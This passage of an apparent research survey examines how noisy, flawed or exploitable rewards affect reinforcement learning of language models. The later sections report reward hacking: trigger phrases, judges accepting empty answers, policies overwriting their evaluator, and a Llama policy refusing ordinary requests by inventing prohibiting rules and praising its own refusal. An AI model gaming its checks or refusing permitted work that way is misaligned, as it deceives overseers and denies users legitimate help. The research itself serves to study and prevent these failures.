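Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used a different kind of flip. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, using 374 problems for training and sampling 16 programs for each. The reward was the share of a problem's three tests that a program passed. With probability p, the software inverted every test result for the whole group, and it made a new random choice each time a problem came up. Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If A is a rollout's correct advantage, its average becomes

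(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

With 20% of groups inverted, the average push is still in the right direction but has 60% of its original strength. The factor 1 − 2p equals J because both error rates are p.

Training on the true test results raised the mean reward on 90 validation problems from 0.487 to 0.890, averaged over two late evaluations. With 5% to 20% of groups inverted, the mean reward stayed within one percentage point of 0.890. It was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%. The best scores fell by about 8 points at 40% and about 30 points at 50%. These comparisons are imprecise, and a moderate loss remains possible at 20%, where the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

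Even when half the groups were inverted, which makes J zero, the best scores averaged 0.599, well above the untrained model's. The software never inverted the penalty of 0.25 for failing to produce a code block, so the model could still learn to finish its answers and format them properly. Some of the improvement at lower noise rates probably has the same cause.

The way errors are grouped also matters. When Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with a 10% error rate, its final reward was 0.883 with whole groups inverted, 0.863 with individual programs inverted and 0.852 with individual test results flipped. Error-free training reached 0.884. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the ranking is provisional, but GRPO's normalization could plausibly explain it. Suppose that eight programs all fail every test. They get the same reward, so there is no update, and inverting the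 whole group doesn't change that. Inverting each program separately with a 10% chance rewards at least one of them in 57% of such groups, and if only one is rewarded, it gets an advantage of +2.65. The update then strongly reinforces an arbitrary wrong program. Over many groups these updates tend to cancel out, but they make training noisier.

In a smaller trial on graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting, the best score was 0.600 without noise, 0.604 with 5% noise and 0.603 with 30%. The untrained model scored 0.540. Plesner and colleagues changed the training algorithm for this trial, so it is weak evidence about whether the two subjects share a threshold.

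Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported even greater tolerance. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using proximal policy optimisation, and inverted the rewards of all rollouts for randomly chosen problems. With 40% of problems inverted, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for error-free rewards. At 50%, training collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise poorly and also did worse with error-free rewards. Lv and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the reasoning ability a model acquires in pretraining.

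They inverted the rewards for whole questions because they expected flipping the rewards of individual rollouts to slow learning without much affecting the final result. Plesner and colleagues found instead that individual flips did more harm than whole-question inversions. Both may be right for their own algorithms, since proximal policy optimisation doesn't depend on the spread of rewards within a group.

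### Why reported tolerances differ

At first sight, these experiments conflict on how much of the gain is lost at a given J. At a J of 0.7 (15% of groups inverted), Plesner and colleagues' runs lost less than one point out of a gain of about 40. At the same J, Rad and colleagues' runs lost 2.2 points out of a gain of 8, or more than a quarter.

Much of the difference probably comes from how long each team trained relative to the size of the task. Plesner and colleagues drew 48 problems per step from only 374, so after 260 steps the model had trained on each problem about 33 times, with new errors each time. Error-free training reached its best score around step 209 on average, so slower runs had time to catch up. Rad and colleagues went through their problems only twice, and accuracy was still rising at the end. If random errors mainly slow learning, they should do little harm in the first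 case and more in the second. The two teams also used different models and kinds of flip, so training length may not be the only cause.

Lv and colleagues' accuracy had levelled off too, within 150 steps. But their result also depends heavily on the starting point of 5%. In another experiment, they stopped checking answers and rewarded the model each time it used one of 40 phrases, such as "We know that" and "First I need to". Accuracy on MATH-500 still reached 70.2%, but later fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space.

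Most of the rise from 5% therefore needs no information about which answers are correct. Error-free checking added 5.6 points to the peak reached with phrases alone, while checking with 40% of questions inverted added 1.8. By this measure, the noise removed about two-thirds of the evaluator's contribution. Rad and colleagues found a similar loss of 60% to 78% of the gain at a J of 0.3. The comparison is rough, because it uses peak scores and because rewarding such phrases may itself teach useful habits. But even when a model gains a lot under noisy rewards, little of that gain may come from the evaluator.

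Lv and colleagues found a similar pattern on open-ended questions, where they used reward models of differing accuracy instead of deliberate flips. A policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model had a net win rate only 4% above that of one trained with a 75%-accurate model, but a policy trained with a 65%-accurate model was clearly worse. Because a reward model's errors depend on the response, these results don't establish a threshold for random errors.

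### Weak tests

Random errors tend to average out because the same output gets different verdicts each time, but a weak test suite gives a wrong program the same reward every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how such repeated errors affect training, using an experiment with a preregistered design and criteria.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO in ten runs of 400 updates, all on the same 250 MBPP problems. Five runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and five used an extended set of about 105 per problem. Zhang then used the extended tests to score all the models on 292 held-out problems from MBPP and HumanEval. Models trained with the extended tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher. The upper limit on that gap, at 95% confidence, was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point threshold Zhang had set in advance for an acceptable gap.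 The upper limit was also below 1.5 points for two other small models.

Weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points compared with the extended tests. About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extended tests, and this share did not grow as training continued. It also did not grow in new runs of 800 updates on the two other models, though the experiment could have missed a modest rise for one of them.

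When a group contains both correct programs and wrong ones that pass the tests, the update makes both more likely and programs that failed less likely. The reward does not favour the wrong programs over the correct ones. The update reinforces only wrong code if every accepted program in the group is wrong. Judged by the extended tests, this happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program.

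Zhang also found no sign that the models were learning a trick to pass the tests. On the problem with the most false positives, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. The untrained models already made most of the same kinds of mistake, so training appears to have rewarded existing errors without teaching new ones. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem to find weaknesses in the original tests. On the problems flagged by this check, 46% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2% on the others.

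The experiment is careful, but its models gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, which left little improvement for weak tests to erase. The data can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be more than a third of the average gain. And if Rad and colleagues' equations are right, a common wrong program comes to dominate the model's answers to a problem only late in training, when the rejected programs have mostly disappeared. Weak tests could do more harm in a run long enough for that to happen.

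### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

A wrong reference answer is a more serious error than a missing test, because the evaluator also rejects every correct output. The false-negative rate is then 1, so J equals minus the false-positive rate and cannot be positive. If the policy rarely gives the reference answer, J is close to zero and the policy learns little from the question. But if 30% of its wrong outputs contain that answer, J is −0.3, and updates on the question tend to reinforce the mistake.

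Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested labels of this kind. They took an existing dataset whose labels were supposedly wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but eight of the first 20 labels they inspected were correct. After checking the whole set with language models and by hand, they removed 16.4% of the problems, which left 12,769 with wrong labels. They then trained the same model on these labels with GRPO.

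Accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on AMC problems after training on the wrong labels than after training on correct ones. But the average training reward was about two and a half times as high with the wrong labels, because the model already tended to give those answers. A developer who chose between the two datasets by training reward would therefore pick the one with the wrong labels.

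With one attempt per problem, the model trained entirely on wrong labels still did better than the untrained model. Zhu and Kang also trained a model with a reward for putting its final answer in a box, whether or not the answer was right, and it did at least as well as the model trained on wrong labels. Since the wrong labels never identified a correct answer, the improvement probably came from learning the expected format. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels fell behind the untrained one by as much as 6.1 points.

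Mixing wrong labels with correct ones did less damage. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong. When half were wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by somewhat over 3 points, and five modified training algorithms did no better than standard GRPO. Lv and colleagues measured a similar drop, 3.8 points, when they inverted the reward on 40% of questions. They compared this drop with a gain of about 70 points from a very low start and call language models robust to noise, while Zhu and Kang compared theirs with the result of training on correct labels and call noise destructive.

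The larger losses come from errors that Lv and colleagues didn't study. Their 150 steps used at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems, so few if any questions came up twice with the same wrong reward. Zhu and Kang trained on their data three times with fixed labels, and in the worst case every label was wrong.

Zhu and Kang's result with random labels is harder to explain. When they replaced the labels with random integers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. A random integer rarely matches any output, so J should be almost exactly zero and most groups should produce no update. But if only one of 16 rollouts matches, its advantage is +3.87. Training may then consist of rare, large updates toward arbitrary answers. Zhu and Kang also used a learning rate five times that of Plesner and colleagues, which would make such updates more damaging. No experiment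 has tested this explanation.

Their evidence from real annotation errors is more useful to developers, because human annotators made the errors and the models were much larger than in the other experiments. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset in which a model turns a question into a database query, and corrected the 62% that had errors. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on each version. On a benchmark that others had corrected independently, models trained on the original questions scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones. However, few datasets have errors in most of their labels, and ten passes through the same 600 questions gave the models many chances to learn the errors.

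### The dispute over random rewards

If a coin toss decides each rollout's reward, J is zero, and training should not improve the model. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, training barely improved it. But Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi point out that the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME problems, which appeared after the model's release. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

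Shao and colleagues explain this by GRPO's clipping rule. If the rule limits changes in a token's probability to 20%, a token with a 1% chance stops gaining at 1.2%, while a token with a 90% chance can rise to 100% without reaching its limit. Random updates could therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in the style of computer code, and doing so more often might make it more accurate.

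*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) tested whether clipping supplies a learning signal by training the same model on coin-toss rewards with and without it. Clipping was active at most 0.2% of the time. It affected how varied the model's outputs were, but according to the paper's analysis it was far too weak to supply a learning signal. A habit of reasoning in code can't be the general explanation either, because *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that rewards unrelated to correctness also helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, Operation and Counterfactual, where it hardly ever used code.

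A second explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that neither model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Prior exposure accounts well for the difference between MATH-500 and the newer AIME problems, but it doesn't explain how random rewards would make a model recall answers that it failed to give before.

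The remaining explanation is that random rewards help models that are already strong at a task, whether or not they have memorised the test. The Llama results in *Mirage or Method?* support this, since they show gains outside the Qwen family. The training prompts also matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math improved when trained with random rewards on mathematics prompts. When trained with equally uninformative rewards on prompts from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, it improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC problems.

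Clipping now looks like the weakest of the three explanations. The other two are compatible, and memorisation may be one reason a model does well on a particular benchmark. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

Some apparent contradictions come from using the same word for different errors. Random *rewards* raised Qwen's accuracy, while Zhu and Kang's random *labels* lowered it. When a coin toss decides the reward, about half the rollouts in a group are rewarded, and every rollout gets an advantage of roughly +1 or −1. When the label is random, almost no rollouts match it, and the rare one that does gets a very large advantage.

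Wrong labels, unlike random rewards, reward particular answers. Shao and colleagues found that they also produced large gains on MATH-500. But Zhu and Kang found that many of the labels in that dataset were correct, and once those were removed, training on it was no better than rewarding the format alone. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that a coin toss depends on neither the answer nor the format, so mislabelled data and formatting can't explain the gains from random rewards.

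Developers can allow for this effect without knowing its cause. They can train a second copy of the model on the same prompts with random or format-only rewards, and test both copies on problems published after the model's release. The difference in accuracy between the two copies measures the evaluator's contribution better than the first copy's total improvement during training does.

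## Errors the model learns to exploit

If a judge accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, but the policy hardly ever writes that phrase, the judge's false-positive rate is close to zero and an audit of the policy's early outputs will probably miss the error. Once the policy learns to write the phrase, the error can ruin a training run that would tolerate random flips of 10% of the rewards. In this failure, called reward hacking, the training reward, which the evaluator gives, keeps rising while the true reward, which an error-free evaluator would give, stalls or falls.

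### How a rare error spreads

In one hypothetical case, the policy solves a problem in 20% of its ordinary attempts, which make up 99% of its outputs. The other 1% contain the phrase and a wrong answer. The judge accepts every correct output and every output with the phrase, and rejects the rest. It therefore accepts 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01, or 20.8%, of outputs. Its false-positive rate is about 1.2% and its J is about 0.99, so it is almost perfect by the measure that matters for random errors.

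The standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is about 0.406, so in a large group an output with the phrase always gets an advantage of (1 − 0.208) / 0.406, or +1.95. An ordinary attempt gets +1.95 if it is correct and −0.51 if it is wrong, which averages −0.02. The update therefore makes the phrase more likely. If the evaluator accepts one kind of output with probability a and the whole group with probability q, that kind gets an average advantage of (a − q) / σ, so it tends to become more common as long as a is greater than q.

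The phrase spreads slowly at first. If 1% of outputs contain it, only about 8% of groups of eight will include it. Once the share reaches 10%, it appears in 57% of groups, so growth accelerates. When nearly every rollout contains the phrase, the judge accepts them all, every advantage is zero and learning stops. By then training has pushed the false-positive rate close to 100% and J close to zero, so the theory of random errors, which predicts improvement only while J is positive, no longer predicts any.

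Training also teaches the policy to solve the problem, which raises the share of ordinary attempts that are correct. If that share reaches 95% before a phrase that the evaluator wrongly rewards has spread through the policy's outputs, the phrase has almost no advantage left. The damage also depends on whether an output can contain the phrase and still be correct.

### Planted errors and their four outcomes

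Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting errors in an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so the team could measure the true reward throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. They set the difficulty so that both models began with a true reward of roughly 0.2 and reached about 0.9 with the perfect checker.

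Some of the planted errors were random. Others depended on the output: the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, accepted answers that were merely close, or accepted anything that contained a chosen word. After training, the models had these first-try accuracies on 500 new problems:

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
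| Accepts a random 50% of wrong outputs | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct outputs | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

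In a delay, the true reward rises more slowly but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it stops rising well below that level, and in a collapse it falls. The label "delay" understates the effect on OLMo when half its correct outputs were rejected, since it finished 13.5 points behind.

The choice of trigger word changed how the policies answered. With "Certainly" as the trigger, Qwen opened with the word and then worked through the sum, usually correctly. With "python", it wrote what looked like a program and then made up the result, because it had no way to run code. The checker accepted the output anyway, so training reinforced a method that almost never gives the right answer.

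The two failures also left the models with different abilities. Given 16 attempts at each problem, Qwen trained with the "Certainly" error solved 90.0% of them, almost as many as the 91.0% it solved after error-free training. It could still solve most of the problems but had not learned to do so reliably. Qwen trained with the "python" error solved only 4.0% in 16 attempts, compared with 86.2% before training.

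### Why average error rates did not predict the outcome

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger. They calculate the advantage that each of the policy's outputs would get from an error-free evaluator, and average it over the outputs that contain the trigger:

C(t) = mean of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain trigger t.

If C(t) is positive, outputs with the trigger are correct more often than the others. If it is negative, they are correct less often. The team then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's outputs before training. Four of the runs show the pattern:

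| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. One such trigger, "reason step by", comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt endlessly without answering. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau even when they were less frequent, because they appeared in correct solutions and training reinforced the two together. Less frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage did little harm. For example, the model stopped writing "let me verify" and learned to do the sums.

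That last result makes sense if exploiting the error competes with solving the problem, even though the checker accepted every output that contained the phrase. A model that is improving quickly soon earns rewards on most ordinary attempts, and a phrase that starts out uncommon may not spread before it loses its advantage over those attempts. The experiments with less reliable triggers fit this account. When the checker accepted wrong outputs with "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit the error. Once a model solves more than half the problems, writing fake code earns less reward than trying to solve them. When the checker accepted these outputs 80% of the time, training was much slower, and Qwen at first headed for collapse but began to recover after about step 100.

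The evaluator's initial average error rate shows none of this. Accepting half of all wrong outputs at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while a word that triggered few false positives at first lowered it by 85. In another test, the team halved the range of the checker that accepted near misses, so that it accepted only those above the correct answer or only those below it. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final result worse, especially for OLMo. A one-sided range probably teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate, whereas the errors largely balance when the range covers both sides.

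A checker that rejected every correct answer written in English began with a false-negative rate near 100%, yet it did less harm than the "python" error. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. A policy can therefore learn to avoid false negatives as well as trigger false positives, as long as some correct outputs still earn a reward.

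The main pattern held across three random seeds, two variants of the training algorithm and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the same planted error can affect two policies differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error involving that word did not harm it. With checkers that accepted near misses, it usually collapsed, whereas the base models had plateaued. The task is also much simpler than most uses of reinforcement learning, and real evaluators rarely accept a feature every time it appears.

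### Overoptimising a reward model

Researchers had described the general problem before RLVR became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on data labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

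They found that the gold score follows a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the original one, a measure of how far the policy has moved. For reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score is

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. If training continues to about 2.7 times that distance, the formula predicts that the whole gain will be gone. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which made the gold score predictable. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller ones.

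Later work showed that the problem also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted these methods well when GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

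The curve relates the average score to distance from the original policy, but it does not identify the flaw that the policy will exploit. Although the curve is smooth, recent experiments with language model judges also show that a policy can switch to an exploit quite suddenly.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered such a flaw when one of their training runs failed. They were using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge to compare the policy's answers with reference answers. The policy's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. The policy was writing only phrases that introduce a solution, without the solution itself, and the judge was accepting them as correct. Gupta and Joshi report that one such phrase eventually made up 94.26% of the outputs.

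The team then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, such as a punctuation mark or the heading of a solution. On questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51.4% of the time on average, compared with 9.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, so a larger judge is not always safer. GPT-4o accepted 10.4% and Claude 4 accepted 0.7%. An audit in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found wide differences among newer models too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one meaningless symbol as the answer to 84.7% of mathematics problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted no tested string on more than 1.5% of the problems.

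Whether a policy finds such a flaw can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026) in which Li, Wu and Liu trained a policy on MATH problems with ten random seeds. Five runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty outputs. The other five did not collapse, although they used the same flawed judge.

Programs that check outputs can also have exploitable errors. The checker for Helff and colleagues' logic problems accepted a list of labels in place of a general rule, and the training reward diverged from the true reward from about step 250. If the policy has access to the evaluator's code, it may learn to change the evaluator instead of the answer. Gupta and Joshi cite *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), in which Wu and Tang trained policies that could overwrite their evaluator. The policies' early attempts to overwrite it failed and they went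 back to ordinary solutions, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when correct solutions seldom earned a reward. By the end of training, one model exploited the evaluator in 99.9% of rollouts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

Earlier training can make an exploit more likely. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi also describe, Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Of eight models that skipped this stage, two learned to hack, but their true reward levelled off rather than collapsing. This agrees with the arithmetic experiments, in which the initial frequency of a trigger helped determine the damage.

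### Do judges that reason resist exploitation?

A judge that reasons before scoring might detect an empty answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general requests with no single right answer. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the team used a stronger evaluator as the standard, the open model gpt-oss-120b. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict the scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the stronger judge's written reasoning. The team then used the judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps.

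When the judge did not reason, at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the policies got nearly perfect scores from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A larger judge only delayed the decline. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly at first and much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

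Reasoning had not solved the problem, despite those scores. When the team read the answers, they found that a Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on personal habits. It claimed that a rule prohibited the task, invented a rule to match, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. It did this in more than 100 answers that the team inspected. The team rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b several times to target this behaviour, but the model still failed to detect it.

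Other judges made the same mistake. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares two models' answers, this policy beat the baseline model 89.6% of the time. It ranked above DeepSeek-R1 and just below OpenAI's o3, although it had only 8 billion parameters and had learned to avoid the task. On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored only 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, also used misleading text to score 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to o3's 86.8%. Policies based on the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

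A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training did not predict how it would perform in training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics but did not reason scored 89.7, and the policies trained with it soon exploited it. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored only 85.9 but produced the policy that scored so well on creative writing. When reasoning judges had not learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, the policies trained with them showed ordinary reward hacking, and their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Judges that did learn from this reasoning may have also acquired gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit the small judge would then exploit gpt-oss-120b too.

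This weakens the usual test for overoptimisation, which looks for a gap between the training evaluator and a better one. If both have the same flaw, there may be no gap. An accurate judge also does not make up for a poor rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, where the stronger judge stayed accurate, judges that saw no rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

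### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

An audit can reveal dozens of flaws in a judge, most of which the policy may never exploit. Lyu and colleagues tested whether developers can tell in advance which one it will exploit first. They reasoned that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore define a pattern's exposure as

exposure = N × p × FP,

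where N is the number of rollouts per step, p is the share of the starting policy's outputs that follow the pattern, and FP is the share of those outputs that the judge accepts. Exposure is the expected number of rewards that the pattern earns per step at the start of training.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the task was mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The team listed 14 known patterns, including empty symbols, gibberish and bare claims that the answer is correct. Because the policy almost never produced them, the team first trained it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by these patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training set, and the team rotated the shares between runs so that the pattern a judge accepted most often was sometimes common and sometimes rare. They then measured p and FP and began reinforcement learning with one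 of seven judges.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest judge false-positive rate in 6 of the 12 runs and was the most frequent in 2. In five runs, it was neither.

Six further runs tested the product more directly, with only two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the training set. In one run, the policy produced the first pattern 2.13% of the time and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems, so with 256 rollouts per step its exposure was 3.3. The judge accepted the second pattern on 90% of problems, but the policy produced it only 0.59% of the time, for an exposure of about 1.4. Before training, the team predicted that the first pattern would win at around step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153. It won at step 60. The team predicted the winner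 correctly in all six runs, and each exploit began within the predicted range.

A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was correct on 97.9% of a balanced set of the policy's ordinary answers, and the model it was fine-tuned from was correct on 93.3%. The policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems, but the less accurate one in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted two of the common patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the other accepted them on 13% and 37%.

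Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of all responses to these problems, so an accepted exploit got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted nearly two-thirds of responses to easier problems, where the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. Developers often choose hard problems because a model can learn more from them, but those problems also give an exploit a larger reward relative to honest attempts.

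Exposure does not predict what the policy does after the first exploit. In six runs, the policy later began to exploit another pattern that the judge accepted more often. Three of these were among the six runs with two planted patterns. Once the first exploit fills most groups, its acceptance rate largely determines the average reward, so any pattern with a higher acceptance rate has a positive advantage. Blocking the first exploit may not help for long. In reruns of two experiments with a rule that rejected it, the policy exploited something else only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the original pattern.

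The main limitation is that the team had to plant the patterns. Of 174,760 responses from the original policy, only 19 followed any of them, and without planting no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. How much each factor contributes also depends on how widely the experiment varied it. Developers can calculate exposure only for patterns they know about, and a list of short, empty answers would not have included the invented rules that Llama-3.1-8B learned to write after hundreds of steps.

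Other research confirms that hacking depends on more than the starting policy and the judge. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when hacking will begin, reports that the same starting policy behaved very differently when researchers changed the order of the problems, the number of rollouts or the learning rate. Some policies that seldom hacked at first found an exploit during training and quickly began using it more often. Exposure may therefore be more useful for ranking known flaws under one training recipe than for estimating the overall risk.

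### Rewards from the policy's own majority vote

Developers who have no reference answers can reward the policy for matching its own most common answer, as in *TTRL*. The policy's answers then serve as the evaluator, so changing them can change which answer earns the reward. The policy can also raise its reward just by giving its most common answer more often.

Training a model on its own majority answers works at first because correct attempts reach the same answer, while wrong attempts tend to reach different ones. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 rollouts per problem. On two training sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained with correct reference answers. On a third, harder set, DAPO, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the training reward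 jumped. By the end, the model responded to almost every problem with a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, which earned the maximum reward because all the rollouts agreed.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026) reports the same rise and fall with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 as the training reward rose. Adjusting the training settings only delayed the collapse, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

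Majority-vote rewards can become less accurate as the policy grows more consistent, even if the majority answers do not change. Suppose that three of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, one gives the correct answer, and four give other wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the first three and wrongly rejects the correct one, but it correctly rejects the other four, so half the rewards are right. Training then makes the majority answer more common. When seven rollouts give that answer and the eighth gives a different wrong answer, only one reward in eight is right.

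He and colleagues proved that, if the model's initial majority answer to a problem stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1. They also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using a related reward based on its confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether it was right or wrong.

The harm this does depends on how often the majority is wrong, which rises steeply with problem difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the majority answer was wrong on 25.85% of MATH-500 problems and 73.33% of the 2024 AIME problems. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on the 2025 AIME problems, where almost none of its majority answers were correct.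 Its rollouts came to agree almost completely, and its accuracy fell to zero.

But strengthening each problem's initial answer cannot explain the whole collapse. That alone would lead the policy to answer each problem with its original majority answer for that problem, which is usually more accurate than a single attempt. It would not lead the policy to give the same answer to every problem. This explanation also does not account for the effect of the number of training problems. When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps, the policy remained stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently collapsed with 512 or more.

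Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this by the parameters that problems share. Some changes to a model, such as a bias toward a particular number, affect its answers to every problem. In Ding's simplified model each problem has two possible answers, and z measures the policy's preference between them. The preference for problem i changes at the rate

(η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (the average of F over all problems),

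where η is the step size, N is the number of problems, F is the push toward a problem's current majority answer, and λ is the strength of the shared bias. The first term is the problem's own learning. It shrinks as N grows, because training visits each problem less often. The second term does not shrink, because the shared bias gets a push from every problem.

If half the problems favour one answer and half favour the other, their effects on the shared bias cancel. But a small imbalance grows while the policy still gives both answers substantial probability on most problems. With three rollouts per problem, that means a probability between about 21% and 79%. When there are few problems, the policy learns separate answers before the imbalance becomes large. When there are many, the probabilities stay in this range for longer, and the shared bias can lead the policy to give the same answer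 to every problem.

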